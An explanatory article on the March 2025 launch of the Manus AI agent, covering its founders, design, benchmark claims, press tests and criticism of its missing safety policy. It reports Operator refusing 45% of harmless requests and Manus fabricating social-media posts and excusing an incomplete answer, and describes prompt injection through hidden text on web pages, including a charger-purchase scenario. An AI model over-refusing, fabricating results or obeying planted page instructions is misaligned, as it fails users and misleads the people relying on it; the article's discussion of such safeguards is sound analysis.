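# The launch of the Manus AI agent in March 2025 and the safety criticism it drew

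## Butterfly Effect and the invitation-only launch

Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, opened its AI agent Manus to invited users in March 2025. The launch video spread quickly, first on Chinese social media and then abroad, and within about a week the waiting list had reached roughly two million people. Critics soon complained that the company had released an autonomous agent without publishing a safety policy. Butterfly Effect later moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta, but the Chinese government then forced the two companies to undo the sale.

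An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing the web or running code, to finish a task. An agent should be able to change a flight on the airline's site, for example, rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. The language model inside is usually a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many different products can run. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) puts the cost of building a cutting-edge system from scratch at tens of millions of dollars, so many startups use another company's model. People in the industry call such a product a "wrapper", often as an insult. Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so critics could call it a wrapper from the start.

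AI agents already existed by March 2025. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* dates Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets Claude control a browser, to October 2024. It dates OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web at length and writes up what it finds, to February 2025. OpenAI also had Operator, which navigates websites by clicking and typing.

### The founders and Monica

Xiao Hong (English name Red), the chief executive, made his first money from tools for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. According to ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025), he began building them as a student in Wuhan, started a company in 2015, and later sold a product for business users to Minglue Technology. He left Minglue in 2022 and founded Butterfly Effect. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that let people use several companies' models through one interface to translate, summarise and draft text.

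Monica was a wrapper, and Xiao openly defended that approach. In interviews translated by ChinaTalk, he recalled that in the spring of 2023 the fastest-growing AI product after ChatGPT was Poe, which he called "essentially a shell around a big model". He told investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal". He also said he would not consider working on large models without enough business to support it. RAISE Summit, a conference where his co-founder later spoke, credits Monica with 20 million users in *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*. In early 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered $30 million for the company, and Xiao turned it down. By the end of that year investors valued the company at nearly $100 million.

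Chief scientist Ji Yichao, who goes by "Peak", was 32 at the launch. He had been releasing software since high school, when he wrote Mammoth, an iPhone browser that was briefly the most downloaded of its kind in China. In his early twenties he raised venture money for Peak Labs, where he built a search engine on a custom language model, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025). The third co-founder, Zhang Tao, who ran product, was a former ByteDance product manager, according to Caixin Global's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025).

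It is unclear when Ji joined. According to ChinaTalk, he joined Xiao in late 2022. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Meta's Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026) lists both Ji and Zhang as joining in 2024, but that may be when they joined the Manus project rather than the company.

Work on Manus began in October 2024, five months before the launch, with the AI coding tool Cursor as one inspiration. Ji said in the launch video that the team had been building "for the past year", which may include an earlier experiment with an AI browser. Manus grew out of that experiment, according to the conference organisers. In Manus' *The First Annual Letter*, the team says the idea proved itself when they watched the system rebuild in one hour a product that had taken them more than a month. The anecdote does not identify the product. The name comes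 from the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "Mens et Manus", or "mind and hand".

The company aimed Manus at users outside China, as it had Monica. Xiao's stated reason was that the overseas consumer market was larger and the domestic one harder. There was also a practical reason, since Manus depended on American models that were not available in China. ChinaTalk pointed out that running a Claude-based product there would have been illegal. Xiao knew that a Chinese-owned agent might meet political trouble abroad, and said of geopolitics that "you can only treat it as an input".

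### The video of 5 March

On the night of 5 March 2025, Ji posted a video on X in which he introduced Manus in fluent English. The video runs nearly four minutes, according to Outlook Business' *Manus AI*. Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* describes the three jobs Manus does in it. Manus sorts through a set of résumés. It searches New York property listings, rates the nearby schools and works out what the buyer can afford. Then it looks for correlations among several stocks. Manus works on remote servers, so the user can close the laptop and come back later for the result. The company says the video cost $24.80, for an editing subscription and the rights to the background music.

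The company's own material shows that Manus launched on 5 March 2025, although ChinaTalk and the conference organisers who hosted Zhang give 6 March. Ji says in the video, which he posted on the Wednesday, that "today we're launching an early preview". The anniversary page, Manus' *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, dates an example from launch day to 5 March 2025. Users in Boston held a first-birthday party on 5 March 2026, as Manus Boston's *Manus Turned One* (2026) records. The later dates probably come from the press, since much of the coverage in China began on the Thursday and English-language reports followed over the next two days.

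Ji called Manus "the first general AI agent", "a truly autonomous agent that bridges the gap between conception and execution", and "potentially a glimpse into AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match people's abilities in every area. The company also announced that Manus had beaten OpenAI's systems on GAIA, a public benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants.

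Three tasks the company chose itself could not establish that Manus was either general or autonomous. Some of the press repeated such claims anyway. *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz* (Luu, 2025) quotes Forbes itself calling Manus "the world’s first fully autonomous AI agent". Asplund makes the narrower, more defensible claim that Manus was the first consumer product to combine browser control, deep research and 29 outside tools in one place. One early user, Yong Qian, told Rai and colleagues that Manus worked through a task list step by step, fixed problems as they came up, and asked questions when it needed new commands. That is a good deal of independence, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were already carrying out multi-step tasks.

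On Thursday 6 March, within a day of its launch, Manus trended on the Chinese social network Weibo, as TechNode's *China's AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (2025) reported. One Weibo topic, about the founder being born after 1990, drew more than 27.8 million reads, according to Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'?* (2025). Traffic brought down the Manus website. Interest abroad lagged at first. In KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek?*, Nikkei Asia counted only about 28,000 YouTube views by Friday morning and noted that X had suspended the Manus account over a "rule violation".

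On 7 March a widely shared post appeared to show Manus quickly completing several desktop tasks, but the video did not show Manus, and Ji later confirmed that it was fake. In *China Chatbot 16*, a newsletter of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, Colville used the episode to argue that hype had made Manus go viral prematurely, while it was still in testing.

People who got access were divided. Victor Mustar, head of product design at the AI company Hugging Face, called Manus "the most impressive AI tool I've ever tried" in a post. The Star's *Debut of Manus AI digital assistant from China causes stir* quotes him alongside complaints about error messages and endless loops. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried Manus, told Rai and colleagues that it was "actually a half-finished product". He suspected that the company had released it early to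 attract investors by being first.

### Invitation codes

Nobody could use Manus without an invitation code, and very few people had one. A market in codes appeared within a day. The prices that news outlets reported vary enormously:

| Report | Price of one code |
|---|---|
| CCTV.com, as quoted in Global Times | 999 to 50,000 yuan ($137 to $6,900) |
| China Daily | nearly 100,000 yuan ($13,797) |
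| The Wall Street Journal | more than $1,000 |

The state-owned China Daily wrote that codes were reselling at its figure on Xianyu, a second-hand trading platform, on 6 March. But CCTV.com was describing listings, and said that sellers were scarce and some refused to negotiate. ChinaTalk repeated a range of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan and added that "whether anyone actually paid that much is another question". None of these reports identifies a buyer at the top prices, so the five-figure dollar sums are best read as asking prices. The Wall Street Journal's figure is more believable for actual resales.

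The size of the queue is also uncertain, because the figures trace back to the company or its circle. MIT Technology Review reported that around 2 million people joined within a week. A Reuters report that Business Recorder carried later in March attributed the same number to the startup. The blurb for Zhang's conference talk gives a figure of 3.5 million and May as the month the company opened access. Joining a waiting list is free, so none of these numbers measures how many people would have used the product, let alone paid for it.

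Critics in China suspected that the company had arranged the shortage. Nikkei Asia reported that some dismissed the launch as a "marketing frenzy". Only a handful of people had used the agent by then, and many of the impressions came from tech influencers with early access. Zhang responded on the afternoon of 6 March that the company "has never allocated any budget for marketing" and used invitations purely because its server capacity was limited. He asked the public to be patient with a startup of a few dozen people, who he said were working overnight to admit more users from the waiting list.

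There is good evidence that the shortage was real. The site crashed, users complained of slow responses and tasks that failed halfway, and Colville cites a report in The Beijing News that only a third of prompts were succeeding because of the traffic. A company faking scarcity would presumably have kept the service running well for the few users it let in.

Zhang's denial does not rule out seeking publicity without a marketing budget, and the company did seek it. ChinaTalk described "a whole sophisticated press push", with an English-language video and early access for chosen YouTubers and Twitter influencers. It suggested that the invitation-only format partly served Xiao's need for mass adoption, but accepted that computing power was also a constraint. Both explanations are probably true, since the company could not have served everyone who wanted access and gave some of its few places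 to people with large audiences.

### "The next DeepSeek"

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek startled Silicon Valley with a model that competed with American ones and that it said had cost a fraction as much to develop. About six weeks later, many Chinese outlets were calling Manus "the next DeepSeek". Like DeepSeek, Manus came from a little-known Chinese company that claimed to have passed OpenAI, this time in agents, which American firms regarded as a key investment. Investors were also looking for a successor to DeepSeek. On 7 March, Hong Kong's main technology index reached its highest level since late 2021, and Nikkei Asia listed the announcements from Manus and Alibaba among the reasons, together with Beijing's promises of support for the industry.

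The comparison with DeepSeek was much weaker on technical grounds. DeepSeek had trained its own models and published papers and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could run and study them. Rai and colleagues noted that Manus came without detailed papers, code or weights; Ji promised only to release some of its models later in the year. An unnamed AI engineer who spoke to Nikkei Asia credited Manus with deploying different tools and models automatically, which he said other companies had not achieved, but he doubted that it was unique and pointed to Claude's Computer Use. He also worried that in the industry, "whenever something AI-related comes up, people immediately start hyping it up".

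ChinaTalk also contrasted the founders' temperaments. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, avoided the press and talked about artificial general intelligence, while Xiao gave long interviews about products and markets. Manus's achievement, if it had one, was assembling a product from other developers' models. DeepSeek's success did not show how hard that was or how long a lead it would give.

Chinese state media reported on Manus early. CCTV.com, the state broadcaster's website, covered it on Thursday 6 March, and the English edition of Global Times followed shortly after midnight on Friday, asking in its headline whether this was "another DeepSeek moment". Colville observes that neither Global Times nor the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper with a similar headline, had tested the agent. Both cited view counts and likes. Other official papers were more cautious. Beijing Daily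 wrote that Chinese engineers and investors had reached no consensus on Manus, whereas they had recognised DeepSeek's importance early. On 10 March Science and Technology Daily advised readers to view its popularity "objectively and rationally".

Two weeks later, on Thursday 20 March, CCTV broadcast its first item on Manus, explaining how the agent differed from DeepSeek's chatbot. Reuters, in Geo News' *Beijing boosts AI startup Manus, as China looks for the next DeepSeek* (2025), described the broadcast as part of a strategy of backing domestic AI firms once they had won recognition overseas. Also on 20 March, the Beijing municipal government announced that a Chinese version of Monica had completed China's required registration for generative AI apps. The approval covered Monica, the older browser assistant, and not Manus. But Manus had formed a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team a week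 earlier, so a Chinese release of the agent looked likely.

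## How Manus worked and what early testers found

Manus combined several language-model agents with a virtual computer for each task and software that controlled the models' input at each step. The fullest account of the design is *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an essay published four months after the launch. By then the team had rebuilt its agent software four times, so some details may not match the version the first invited users tried in March.

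### From request to finished file

A user might upload twenty résumés and ask for a ranked spreadsheet, much like the first task in the launch video. The request goes to an executor agent, the only part of the system that users interact with. A planner agent and a knowledge agent work behind it, and the executor has no access to their inner workings. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), Ji said this split helped control the length of the context, which is all the text a model takes in before producing its next output.

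Manus carries out the task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. E2B, the company that supplied the sandboxes, describes each one as a small virtual machine with a Chromium browser, a command line and a file system, where the agent can run Python, JavaScript or Bash code. A session can last for hours. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the damage stays inside the sandbox, but anything it does on other people's websites through the browser has effects outside it.

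The agent then works in a loop. The model reads the context and picks one action from a fixed list, such as opening a page or running a command. The sandbox carries out the action and returns a result, such as the text of a web page or an error message. Manus adds both to the context, which the model rereads before choosing the next action. Ji says the average task takes around 50 of these tool calls. With the résumés, one call might unpack the files, the next might open the first résumé, and one near the end would write the spreadsheet that the user downloads. Some jobs produce a web page instead. When asked about Tesla stock, Manus built an interactive dashboard and published it at a public address.

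Most of Ji's essay deals with the problems this loop creates. The context grows at every step, and the models read about 100 tokens (word fragments) for each one they write. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a million tokens of input cost $3, or $0.30 if the provider can reuse its computation from an earlier, identical stretch of text. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the reading alone costs 30 cents per step without reuse and 3 cents with it. Reuse works only up to the first difference between the old text and the new, so the team never edits earlier steps, and Ji warns against putting the exact time at the top of the model's instructions.

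The same constraint applies to the list of tools, because it sits near the start of the context. Manus leaves the full list in place and blocks the model from producing the names of tools that do not suit the current stage. All browser tool names begin with "browser_" and all command-line tool names begin with "shell_", so the software can block a whole group at once.

A long task can still overflow the context, and models tend to get worse well before they reach the limit. Manus therefore uses files as its memory. It can drop a web page's text from the context as long as it keeps the address, so it can reopen the page later. Ji argues that every deletion should be reversible because nobody can predict which detail will matter ten steps later.

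Manus also keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it finishes each item. This puts the plan back at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it. Manus keeps failed actions in the context too, because the team found that this makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

The résumé job is also one of Ji's examples of failure. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20, it often repeated actions because its context was full of similar ones, and it sometimes made things up. The team responded by slightly varying the wording and format of the records. Ji's essay gives no before-and-after figures for this or any other technique.

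### Borrowed parts and the "wrapper" charge

In the launch video, Ji said only that Manus used "several distinct models". Within days, a user on X obtained runtime files from a Manus sandbox. The files listed 29 tools and pointed to Claude Sonnet and to Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser.

Ji replied publicly and confirmed the basic architecture. According to The Decoder, he said Manus was running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several versions of Qwen fine-tuned for particular jobs, but he did not say which model did which job. The team was testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He also said that Manus would not exist without open-source software. He played down the files, saying that the code in the sandbox was only lightly obfuscated and only received commands from the agents. The files could therefore reveal Manus's tools, but little about how it planned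 its work.

Manus was literally a wrapper, because it was built on other companies' models. People who use the word as an insult also imply that the engineering around the model is trivial, which is harder to defend. At Peak Labs, Ji had watched GPT-3 make his own models irrelevant overnight. Using other companies' models let his team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks, and Manus would benefit whenever those models improved.

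Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, took the company's side on this point in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*. He saw "no deep technical insight" in Manus, but argued that existing models had been good enough to build it and that nobody he knew of had publicly done so. Shawn Wang, who runs the AI engineering publication Latent Space, told ChinaTalk that industry opinion had almost reversed, and that many people now saw the model as the commodity and the product built on it as the source of value.

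Later measurements support the claim that the surrounding software matters. *GAIA Benchmark*, a Princeton University leaderboard, gives results for the same models in two agent programs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the accompanying paper, identifies the programs as Hugging Face's Open Deep Research and Princeton's HAL Generalist Agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 56% of the questions correctly in the Princeton program and 37% in the Hugging Face one, which also cost three times as much to run. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both programs scored about 50%. The model also mattered a great deal. The Princeton program scored 64% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a high reasoning setting and 36% with DeepSeek V3.

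The results on that leaderboard show that two teams can get very different performance out of the same model, so "just a wrapper" is a weak criticism of a product's quality. Manus is not on the leaderboard, so the results do not measure how good its own engineering was. The criticism applies better to Manus's business, because Anthropic both supplied its main model and sold a competing agent. Ball thought it very likely that the big labs' future agents would overtake products like Manus. He also suspected that part of Manus's edge came from having fewer guardrails.

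### The GAIA scores

The company based its claim to have beaten OpenAI on the benchmark that Mialon and colleagues introduced in *GAIA* (2023). According to *AIOS* (2024), the benchmark has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions need at most five steps and few tools, level 2 questions need five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions need long sequences of steps and varied tools.

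On its landing page, Manus (2025) compared its scores with those of OpenAI's Deep Research and the best earlier system. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) also gives scores for the consensus answer across 64 tries, which Manus left out of its chart. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the human scores, which come from the annotators who checked the questions.

| GAIA level | Manus, one try | Deep Research, one try | Deep Research, 64 tries | Best earlier system | People |
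|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% | 67.9% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 42.3% | 87.3% |

Leaving out the 64-try scores was reasonable, since Manus had only one try at each question. The chart's design was less fair because its axis started at 30%, as The Decoder pointed out. At level 3, this made the bar for Manus look more than 50% longer than the bar for Deep Research, though its score was about 20% higher. At level 2, the two systems were practically tied.

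The company ran the test itself and named no outside tester. It took the figures for Deep Research from OpenAI's announcement rather than running both systems under the same conditions. It did use standard mode and the same configuration as the public product, rather than the slower high-effort mode. The company said this was "for reproducibility", but few outsiders had access to the agent in March 2025 and none had the code.

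It is also unclear whether Manus answered GAIA's public set of 165 questions, whose answers anyone can look up, or its private set. The public set has only 26 questions at level 3, so if the company used it, the ten-point lead at that level comes to two or three questions. OpenAI had found the answers "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites during its own test. The Manus page mentions no such precaution. An agent that browses the web freely could find the answers without anyone intending it, and the company published nothing that would let outsiders rule this out. The scores are plausible for a good agent of the time, but they are still the company's own claim.

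Even a perfectly run GAIA test would have left out much of what the launch video promised. The benchmark deliberately excludes uploading files and posting comments, according to *AIOS*. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, according to Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, so the test cannot grade tasks with no single right answer, such as ranking job candidates or choosing an apartment. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an agent will do the same thing twice. The Princeton page rates an agent that got 68.5% of the answers right as slightly more reliable than one that got 79.2%.

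### Hands-on tests

The most detailed press test was Caiwei Chen's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test* (2025) in MIT Technology Review. Chen gave Manus three jobs, starting with a list of notable reporters who cover technology in China. Manus returned five names and five "honorable mentions", with examples of work for only some of them. When Chen asked why, its reply cited time constraints. She told it to be thorough, and it produced 30 names with outlets and notable work, in a file she could open in Word or Excel. A few entries listed former employers, which Manus corrected when she told it to look again. Many news sites blocked the agent, though Chen could take over its browser to solve the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. This first job took a little over an hour.

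Chen next asked for two-bedroom apartments in New York that met a list of conditions. Manus took "some kind of outdoor space" to mean a private terrace or balcony and excluded apartments without one. After she clarified, it gave her a broader list, sorted under headings such as "best value". The whole task took less than half an hour, including corrections.

Chen's last and largest task for Manus was to come up with 50 nominations for Innovators Under 35, the magazine's annual list of young innovators. After three hours it had full profiles of only three people. When she pressed it for the rest, it produced 50 names, but far too many came from certain universities and fields. Chen gave up when the system warned that further text might make it perform worse. Her feedback had worked on the two smaller tasks but not on this one, as one would expect from Ji's account of overfull contexts.

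Chen also ran into crashes and messages that the servers were too busy to start a task. She found that Manus failed more often than Deep Research, and cited a report in the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a task cost about $2, a tenth of what it cost with Deep Research. The $2 figure is plausible given Ji's later figures. Fifty calls with 20,000 input tokens each would use a million input tokens, which would cost between $0.30 and $3 at the prices he quotes.

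Other testers had worse results. According to BGR's summary of TechCrunch's tests, Manus failed to order food or reserve a restaurant table, and hit an error after half an hour of building a game. The company responded that the main purpose of the closed beta was to "stress-test various parts of the system and identify issues". Business Insider reported that Manus had fabricated social media posts. This is arguably worse than a crash, because users have to check the sources to notice it.

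heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* describes a failure that shows the memory problem directly. Manus stopped partway through writing a program, and the unfinished source file contained a notice that part of the file had been left out "to save on context". A message meant to help the model manage its memory had ended up in the user's code. In another case, Manus ran out of context on one task but recovered the data from that task's sandbox and carried on in a new one, at the price of a second task from the tester's quota.

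Ball had the best-known success with Manus. He briefly used someone else's account to give it two tasks, one of which was booking a train on Amtrak's website. OpenAI's Operator had consistently struggled with that, but Manus managed it on the first attempt, though Ball stopped before paying because he did not trust the company behind Manus with his card details. He also saw Manus lose track of one task and get stuck in an endless loop in another. In Hyperdimensional, he called it the best agent of its type he had used, but added that he had never used one he would call good. He still preferred Deep Research for research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist quoted by Fortune (2025), found Manus slower than Deep Research but praised the quality of its results.

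These reports are more consistent than they seem. Manus did best on tasks that ended in a list or a document, with someone watching and correcting it. On websites where it had to make a booking or place an order, it had one near-complete success and two failures. Ball's result shows that Manus could book a train but is very weak evidence of how often it would do so, since an agent that fails half the time will still succeed on half its first tries. The failures are just as hard to interpret, because the servers were overloaded that week and testers could not tell whether the model or a lack of capacity had caused a failure. Wang told ChinaTalk that members of his Latent Space community had run Manus and Operator side by side and that Manus "consistently came out on top". That is a better kind of comparison, but he did not say how many tasks they ran or how they scored them.

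Phoenix New Media (2026) reported that Manus 2.0, released on 28 September 2026, gives each agent its own computer, email address, phone number and wallet to spend from.

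## The complaint that Manus had no published safety policy

Manus could browse, run code and fill in forms for hours on a user's behalf. Within about a week of the launch, commentators were asking what the company had done to make that safe, and they found no published policy. "Policy" could mean two different documents. Large model developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which deal with catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. A company that sells an agent can also publish what the agent refuses to do, when it asks before buying something, how it resists hostile websites and what the company does after an accident. People giving Manus errands had far more reason to want this second document than a plan for catastrophes.

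### What OpenAI published about Operator

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), released with the Operator agent that January, applies the framework to four dangers: persuasion, cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources. It grades each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or lower once safeguards are in place. Operator scored medium for persuasion and low for the rest.

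Much of the card covers more ordinary dangers, such as prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page or file for instructions.

| Danger | Safeguard | Result in OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses | Refused 97% of harmful tasks |
| The model makes a mistake | The agent asks before purchases, emails and deletions | Asked in 92% of the cases where it should have |
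| The task is too risky to delegate, such as a bank transfer | The agent refuses | Refused 94% of such tasks |
| A page contains planted instructions | Training and other measures that make the model more resistant | Fell for 23% of 31 test scenarios, down from 62% |
| A page contains planted instructions | A separate monitor pauses the agent | Caught 99% of 77 attempts |

OpenAI also tested the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. The model made 13 errors, five of them hard to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have prevented these errors. OpenAI estimated that having the model ask the user first cut the risk by about 90%.

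OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and it warned that attackers would find new methods. The card also describes monitoring for abuse after release but doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing incidents, a promise an agent maker could reasonably make. Still, a reader could learn roughly how often Operator failed and what safeguards were meant to keep a failure from affecting the user's bank account.

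### The exchange on ChinaTalk

The complaint comes mostly from a podcast discussion that ChinaTalk published shortly after the launch. Dean Ball said he had not checked the company's website thoroughly but would be "very surprised" if the company had a safety and security framework or a responsible scaling policy, or had commented on the EU's code of practice for AI. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, had looked and "could not find one thing that the CEO has said" about safety.

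The evidence at the time was one commentator's expectation and Krishnan's unsuccessful search for statements by Xiao. This was a fair reason for suspicion but not a thorough check, and Krishnan did not say whether he had searched in Chinese.

Ball then went further, saying that Manus "doesn't have any guardrails" and that this was probably part of why it beat Operator. OpenAI and Anthropic had reputations to protect and employees who would object to such a release. He said that state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission would have come after OpenAI if it had shipped an agent like that.

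"Any guardrails" is too strong, because Manus ran largely on Claude, which refuses some requests, and Ball had used the agent only briefly. He was right that caution has drawbacks. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially careful, and in one test it refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. But this caution does little to explain why Operator kept failing to book an Amtrak ticket in Ball's own comparison. OpenAI advertised ticket booking as one of Operator's uses, and asking the user to confirm a purchase delays it without preventing it. Operator worked from screenshots and often misread them, whereas Manus could also work with a page's text. This difference may explain as much of the gap in performance as the guardrails do.

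Krishnan objected to calling any of this safety and saw it as "engineering concerns, misuse concerns". He thought people were applying the AI safety debate of 2023 to programs that could barely book a train ticket. He was glad that "somebody without a responsible scaling policy" was showing what agents could do. He agreed that prompt injection was a real and new problem, but thought nobody would solve it without building agents and trying them.

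OpenAI's tests are a partial answer to him. Before the release, outside testers attacked Operator using mock websites and emails, and after one session OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The testers had to avoid causing real harm, so they may have missed the worst cases, and OpenAI expected to learn more from public use. Butterfly Effect could have run smaller tests of this kind before handing out invitation codes. Users need to know if the agent asks before it pays, regardless of whether the results are classed as safety or engineering.

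Shawn Wang argued that if American companies held back for safety reasons, Chinese companies would launch first. He wanted American companies to move fast and build safeguards into their language models during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Manus was already a test of that idea, since its main model was American and came with safeguards.

### What the borrowed models' safeguards leave out

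Butterfly Effect trained no foundation model, so a full frontier safety framework would have suited it badly. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes testing by the company's staff and outsiders for deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) and misuse such as fraud or incitement to violence. A startup of a few dozen people would add little by repeating those tests. Ball made a similar point about customers, arguing that a dentist automating a practice does not gain much from OpenAI's policy on biological weapons.

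OpenAI's handling of Operator suggests an approach that requires less testing. The company carried over GPT-4o's grades for persuasion and cybersecurity, and reran only the two evaluations whose results might change when the model could control a computer. One covered help with biological work, such as ordering synthetic DNA, and the other covered acquiring resources, such as rented computing power. An agent maker could likewise rely on its supplier's results and retest where its own tools add capabilities.

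Those tools can greatly change the results. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts in an earlier test, while Operator did so in 10%, and OpenAI blamed much of Operator's trouble on misreading long strings of characters on screen. Manus gave its models a command line and files as well as a browser, so neither Claude's results nor Operator's would automatically apply to it. Butterfly Effect had also fine-tuned its versions of Qwen, which can weaken a model's refusals, so Alibaba's test results might not hold for those versions either.

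The everyday risks are harder to leave to the model's supplier. Claude can decline to help with fraud, but it cannot determine which of two people named Chen the user meant to email. Its training may help it resist planted instructions, but OpenAI's model still followed 23% of them, and OpenAI relied on a separate monitor to catch attacks that the model missed. An agent system may also divide a harmful task so that the model handles only steps that look harmless on their own.

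*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, argues that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools and memory as well as the underlying model, so buyers who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured. Wang's proposal would protect Manus users against some misuse of the product by others, but much less against an agent that misunderstands them.

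### Who pays for a harmful purchase

Ball also worried about liability. If Manus caused harm, he said, an American court would have to deal with the user who gave the instruction, several underlying language models and a Chinese company that was almost certainly out of reach unless the victim sued in Beijing.

Suppose a user in Chicago asks Manus to buy a cheap laptop charger. A seller has hidden text in a product page telling AI agents that its charger is the approved choice, and Manus orders it. The charger overheats and sets fire to the apartment next door, and the neighbour wants compensation. The seller is most to blame but may be impossible to find.

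The user is the easiest person to sue, but he asked for an ordinary charger and never saw the page. If Manus had shown him the order and he had approved it, he would bear more of the blame. A confirmation step therefore helps settle responsibility as well as prevent mistakes.

Manus picked the charger, so the company that makes Manus looks like the natural defendant. The neighbour first has to work out which company that is and where to sue it. Manus' *Data retention policy* names Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., and "Pte. Ltd." is the usual ending for a private company in Singapore, but Staufer and colleagues give the Cayman Islands as the place of incorporation. American courts sometimes hear claims against foreign companies that sell to American customers, so Ball probably overstated the barrier, though collecting the money would be harder than winning the case.

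The model suppliers have money, and Anthropic is in the United States. But Anthropic could answer that it sold a general-purpose model and had no control over the tools that Butterfly Effect attached to it. The neighbour might not know which supplier to blame, since Manus used both Claude and Qwen and Butterfly Effect had not explained what each model did. The neighbour would probably need Butterfly Effect's logs to find out.

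Ball wanted to keep such cases almost entirely out of tort law, which covers injuries between people who may have no contract. He proposed that the parties agree in advance who pays for what, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms and settling disputes. Wang replied that people would still have to litigate the contracts. A worse problem is that Ball's idea works for losses among the parties to a contract but does little for outsiders. In the charger case, a contract between the user and Manus can settle who refunds the price, but the neighbour never signed one.

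He called the absence of liability a moral failing and did not argue for inaction. He also warned that a shocking first case could push courts into setting a bad precedent that they would find hard to undo.

### Pressure on the larger labs

The Economist focused more on how Manus would affect other companies. It argued that any firm with the right off-the-shelf parts and a willingness to take risks could have built such an agent, and that Manus stood out because its makers had released it. American labs had often been slow to release new systems, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI took nine months to release its GPT-2 model in full in 2019, and Google kept its LaMDA chatbot in-house for more than two years. Their agents also handed control back to the user at regular intervals. The magazine thought the labs could no longer take their time because upstarts were catching up. It wanted regulators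 and companies to monitor the systems already in use, respond quickly to harm and withdraw dangerous ones. It saw little sign that Manus had yet done anything dangerous.

This overstates the contrast between Manus and the labs. Manus was open only to people with invitation codes, and OpenAI had released Operator to a limited group six weeks earlier. American labs were also putting pressure on each other before Manus launched. In January The Decoder (2025) relayed a report that concerns about prompt injection had delayed Operator, and noted that the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its own agent without proper safeguards. On 11 March OpenAI opened Operator's underlying model to selected developers, probably too soon after the Manus launch to be a response to it. Manus may well have added to the pressure by making delay look like a greater disadvantage.

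Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed by the product. In his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, he called the episode "the Manus Marketing Madness" and judged that Manus "wasn't entirely hype" but that there was very little to "that Claude wrapper". If he was right, Manus posed little technical threat to the labs. The Economist's argument could still hold, because it depends mainly on whether customers prefer an agent that interrupts them less.

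### What the company has published since

At the end of 2025, there was still very little public information about Manus's safety measures. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about each agent as of 31 December, including eight fields on safety covering topics such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. They could fill in only one for Manus, which tied it with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the least information. By their figures, the 12 agents in the same category, chat assistants with tools, averaged 4.5 fields. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one with all eight. They also list Manus among eight agents with security incidents or reported concerns, which largely involve prompt injection.

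An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, not that the agent has no safeguards. They did not test any agent's behaviour. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Manus was not the only agent with missing documentation. Ten of the agents had no documented safety framework, and only four had a system card of their own, like Operator's.

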